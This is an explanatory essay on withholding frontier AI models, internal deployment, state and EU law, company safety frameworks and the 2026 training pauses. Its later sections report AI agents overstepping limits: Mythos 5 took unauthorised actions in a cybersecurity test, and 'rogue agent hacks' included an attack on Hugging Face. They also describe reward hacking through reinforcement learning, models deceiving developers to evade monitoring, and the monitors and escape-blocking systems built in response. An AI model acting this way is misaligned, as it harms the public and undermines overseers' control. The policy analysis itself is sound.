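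How long the head start lasts depends on how soon attackers get an equivalent model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, announced in April, anyone could download something comparable by October or November. Keeping a model from honest users for longer than that does little to stop attackers. Security fixes can also help attackers. In Epoch AI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

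Attacks did increase that autumn, though apparently not because of newly found flaws. In early November, officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the record number of fixes (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Finding unknown flaws early does not protect an organisation from attacks on known flaws it hasn't fixed.

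So early access helped defenders who could act on what they found, but this doesn't establish that everyone else needed to wait. Mosk compared organisations that had the model with organisations that didn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to the public in February 2026. A public release would have given attackers a better tool, but it would also have given one to the independent researchers, volunteers and foreign companies that Anthropic left out.

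### Short-term and long-term risks

Both sides accept that release helps criminals and competitors, and that a company can keep using a model it withholds. They disagree mostly about which risks matter more and over what period. The table gives the likely effect of withholding a model while its developer keeps using it.

| Risk | Over weeks or months | Over several years | What the answer depends on |
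| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Lower, if defenders have the model | Unclear | How much defenders fix before attackers catch up |
| Biological weapons | Lower | Unclear | Whether refusals work, and what defences people build |
| Competitors speeding up | Lower | Somewhat lower | Whether the leader uses its lead for safety |
| Misaligned successors | About the same | Probably higher | How much research the model does, and who checks it |
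| Concentration of power | Slightly higher | Higher | How far internal models get ahead |

For human misuse, the post estimates that delay helps in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. By then, the worst weapons may come from technologies that future AIs invent, and whether society has learned to handle AI will matter more than whether a company once delayed a particular model.

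Two people who agree on every figure from the Mythos programme could therefore still give opposite advice about withholding. Someone who expects a catastrophic cyberattack this year and the automation of AI research in 20 years should favour it, while someone who expects that automation within two years should worry more about what the model is doing inside the lab.

Delaying release could also be a first step towards delaying internal use. A company that builds procedures to stop a launch might later use them to stop a research project. According to the post, this is very possible, and people who support delay for this reason should say so. So far there is little sign of such a shift at Anthropic, whose staff kept using Mythos while the public waited for access.

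### Access for outside researchers

Letting outsiders study a model before the public can use it would avoid part of this trade-off. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers could look for signs of misalignment and describe what they found, while the company watched for misuse. If each researcher had 100 conversations a month with the model, human reviewers who read one in every thousand would have a manageable 1,000 transcripts a month. Capping each researcher's use would also make distillation harder.

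Monitoring is less useful when the research itself looks like an attack. A researcher testing whether a model without safeguards will help design a weapon asks the same questions as someone who wants the weapon. Companies have been reluctant to share models without safeguards even with academics.

A smaller group of users is easier to monitor, but the public learns less from it. Partners in the Mythos programme at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies and the public. By October, Anthropic had three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the one that suited their work.

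*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that limited access probably misses most of the benefits of release. Selected experts test what they were invited to test, so they miss the unplanned things that millions of users would try. Limited access also leaves power concentrated, since the developer decides who is included. The Mythos programme gave large American companies a defensive tool that Chinese and Russian firms couldn't get, even if their intentions were good.

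## How laws and company policies treat unreleased models

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which models to withhold and which outsiders can access them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now limit that freedom, as do companies' published safety policies. Some of these rules apply as soon as a company starts training a model, others when its staff use it, and others only when an outsider gets access.

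### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies from the start of a large enough training run. Some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table is based on AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

| Event | Duty | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training starts | Report critical safety incidents, and don't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
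| Training starts | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how the company protects unreleased weights | Large developers |
| Staff use the model | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers |
| Outside testers get access | Nothing new | Nobody |
| Partners or the public get access | Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones |

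A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Because the definition includes storage, the law covers even a model that a lab stores securely and never runs.

The law counts giving partners access to a model as deployment, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer must therefore publish its transparency report at a limited release, which may be months before the public can use the model. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense in April 2026, when it gave partners the model to secure their software. The same day, it published a system card, which the law accepts as a transparency report. It is less clear whether Anthropic had already deployed the model in March, when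 some customers had access. Anthropic described them as testing the model, and if that was the main purpose of their access, it did not count as deployment.

A large developer sends its summaries on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so state officials may know about a dangerous internal model long before the public does. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments for their internal models, but legislators dropped this requirement in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

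The law's definition of a critical safety incident has two surprising omissions. It covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so if a foreign government stole a company's best unreleased model, the company would not have to report the theft under this rule until someone was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count only if it caused injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk.

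The revenue threshold also favours companies that release nothing. Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell, so it is presumably not a large developer. Even if it trained the world's strongest model and used it every day, it would not have to publish a framework or send the state any summaries. It would have to publish a transparency report only if it let outsiders use the model. It would still have to report incidents and avoid misleading people.

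### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act defines deployment in the same words as SB 53 and imposes nearly the same duties. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state. A large developer that trains or uses a model there therefore has to register even if it never plans to release the model. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November.

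The registration statement lists a company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models. The company renews it every two years or when the information changes. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips. A company that breaks the other main rules, including the rule that it follow its own safety framework, can be fined $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

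New York is stricter than California in a few other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must send their internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. The office in charge may also write rules requiring further reports, so it could eventually ask about individual internal models.

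The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company could avoid it by keeping a model out of the state, but a New York office where staff use the model would probably bring it under the act. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

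The European Union's AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and reviews the arguments on both sides.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place an AI *system* on the market or put it into service, but for general-purpose AI *models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it mentions only placing on the market. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the act, placing on the market means first making something available on the EU market. Putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". Read literally, the act covers a system that a company uses internally but not the model inside it.

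The argument that Pistillo finds most persuasive gets around this in four steps:

1. A company connects its new model to tools, code and computers so that staff can work with it. The model is now part of an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU start using the system, so the company has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.
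4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although nobody outside the company can use the model.

In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that an internal research model is not essential because it could build its products with older models, only more slowly.

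This exemption probably would not help a frontier developer. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk (the act's category for models that could cause large-scale harm) should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exemption to models without systemic risk.

#### Arguments against coverage

According to AGORA's copy, the act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion clearly covers a model while the company is training it and running safety tests, but applies less clearly once staff rely on the model for their work. It covered Mythos Preview during the model's 24-hour review, but arguably stopped covering it when Anthropic opened the model to its staff, if any of them were in the EU.

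Another exclusion covers models and systems that a company builds and uses solely for *scientific* research and development. The act contrasts this with product-oriented research but defines neither term. Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a factory process.

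By that analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a model that writes the training code for next year's product would not be. A frontier model kept only for safety research is harder to classify, because its purpose is scientific but it is larger than a laboratory experiment. It would not be exempt if staff also used it to improve products.

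A company could also challenge the use of Recital 97. European courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles. The article on the act's scope mentions putting systems, but not models, into service, so the company could argue that the recital adds something legislators omitted. The counterargument is that it would be odd for the act to cover weak, specialised systems inside a company but not the general-purpose models that worry people most.

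The case that the EU AI Act covers unreleased models seems stronger than the case against, at least where staff in the EU use a frontier model for ordinary work. It is weaker if an American company gives the model only to staff in California. The act can still apply if people in the EU use the model's output, for example if the company sends research results from the model to a European office. But nobody knows how strictly regulators or courts would apply this rule, or how they would find out about such use.

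#### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable.

Signatories to the code must describe in a detailed Model Report how they use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must check the models the code covers for that ability.

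However, these rules may produce little information about a model that never leaves the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, developers owe the detailed report when they place a model on the market. For internal models, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. They might learn how a company assesses risk in general, but not what its best unreleased model can do. It is disputed whether using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. If it did, the detailed report would be due much earlier.

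### Three gaps in the laws

In a January 2026 paper, Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules and found three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

California and New York both require a large developer's framework to explain how it reviews risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. A developer could describe six months of daily use by a hundred engineers as a trial, and therefore not extensive.

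The rules also rely too much on one-off or occasional assessments of models that keep changing. If a company treats each round of training, new permission or connection to another model as minor, it may never have to reassess the model, even if the changes together make it far more capable. The EU ties reassessment to significant changes, but leaves developers to judge which changes are significant.

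Even quarterly reports can arrive after a model's internal phase has ended. Suppose a company sends them at the end of January, April, July and October. If it opened a model to its staff on February 24 and to partners on April 7, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the state would get its first summary about the model's internal use at the end of April, after partners had access.

Finally, regulators depend on companies to tell them which models exist, which can make even strong powers ineffective. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about. The bill's ban on deploying models without complying would have no effect on a company that kept its model to itself. New York's register provides part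 of the missing information by identifying the companies.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies act before a product reaches the market. The US stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit their plans before testing on people. Kwon and Casper suggest that AI laws could similarly apply based on how a model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive computers. This would fit the danger well, but it would depend on companies' own reports. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it might cover a harmless model that summarises millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that needs to run for only a few hours.

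Companies also have legitimate secrets to protect, and regulators need secure systems and technical staff before they can handle detailed evidence about unreleased models. Confidential reports to the state are a reasonable start, but officials cannot tell from a summary whether it is accurate, and they may depend on employees to expose false summaries. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if they work on the risk of critical incidents, while the RAISE Act has no such protection.

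### Export controls on released models

The most forceful American action of 2026, the June export controls, affected models that had already been released. The controls made the best public model, Fable 5, unavailable to its users for 19 days, which lowered the released frontier by about a point but did not change the existing frontier.

The controls do not seem to have delayed development for long, if at all, since Anthropic had the stronger Model 2 by August. A government that controls only access to finished models can widen the gap between what a company has and what the public can use, while the company keeps training better models.

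### What companies require of themselves

Developers' own policies cover more of the period before release than most of the laws do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest example, because it requires some safeguards for development and large-scale internal use as well as for release. Anthropic's policy also covers development, though since February 2026 the company's restraint has depended partly on what its competitors do.

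The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Pistillo, has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first if it could make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model can cross either before it has any customers, since both concern what it could do inside a lab. However, a threshold only helps before release if the company tests for it before staff start using the model.

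SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. If it makes a major change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore remove an inconvenient rule about internal models, as long as it explained why.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

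Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training that summer, rather than only delaying a release. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks.

Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic applied the pause to unreleased models, although it had learned of the problem from Mythos 5, which it had already released to vetted partners.

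Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat or cause harm to complete its tasks. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, and Redwood thought OpenAI's models had been trying to get a high score rather than following a long-term plan. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but it also suggests that more training of the same kind could make the behaviour worse, which is a good reason to stop training rather than only postpone a launch.

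The companies also added safeguards that protect the public from models it can't use and may not know about. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and ends the task. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

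The pauses probably had little effect on the frontier. At the usual pace, two weeks of progress adds about half a point to Epoch AI's index. That overstates the effect if other training continued or another company had the best model. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Outsiders could not have checked at the time whether the training had stopped, and rivals had no obligation to stop theirs.

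More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. An agreement to slow development would have to cover training, since a company could follow any limit on releases while its internal models kept improving.

### Which frontier each rule implies

These rules differ in whether they apply to a model once it exists or only once people outside the company can use it. None of them requires determining which model is the best in the world.

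| Rule | Earliest event that matters | Frontier it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Start of a large training run | Existing |
| RAISE Act | Development or use in New York | Existing |
| EU AI Act | Internal use on the broad reading, market release on the narrow one | Existing or released, depending on the reading |
| June 2026 export controls | Use by people outside the company | Released |
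| OpenAI's framework | Development | Existing |
| Google DeepMind's research thresholds | A model's ability to speed up research | Existing |
| Anthropic's current policy | Development, with restraint partly tied to its lead | Existing, though it can see only part of its rivals' |
| Summer 2026 pauses | Training | Existing |

Under the two state laws, officials receive information about the use of existing models, while the public gets a transparency report only when a third party gains access to one. This trigger for public reporting falls between the two frontiers, because a limited release requires a report even if the public cannot use the model.

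Both laws could also fail to cover a model that advances the existing frontier, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, a company could build the best model in the world with less computing power than that, and neither state's law would apply to it, even after its public release.
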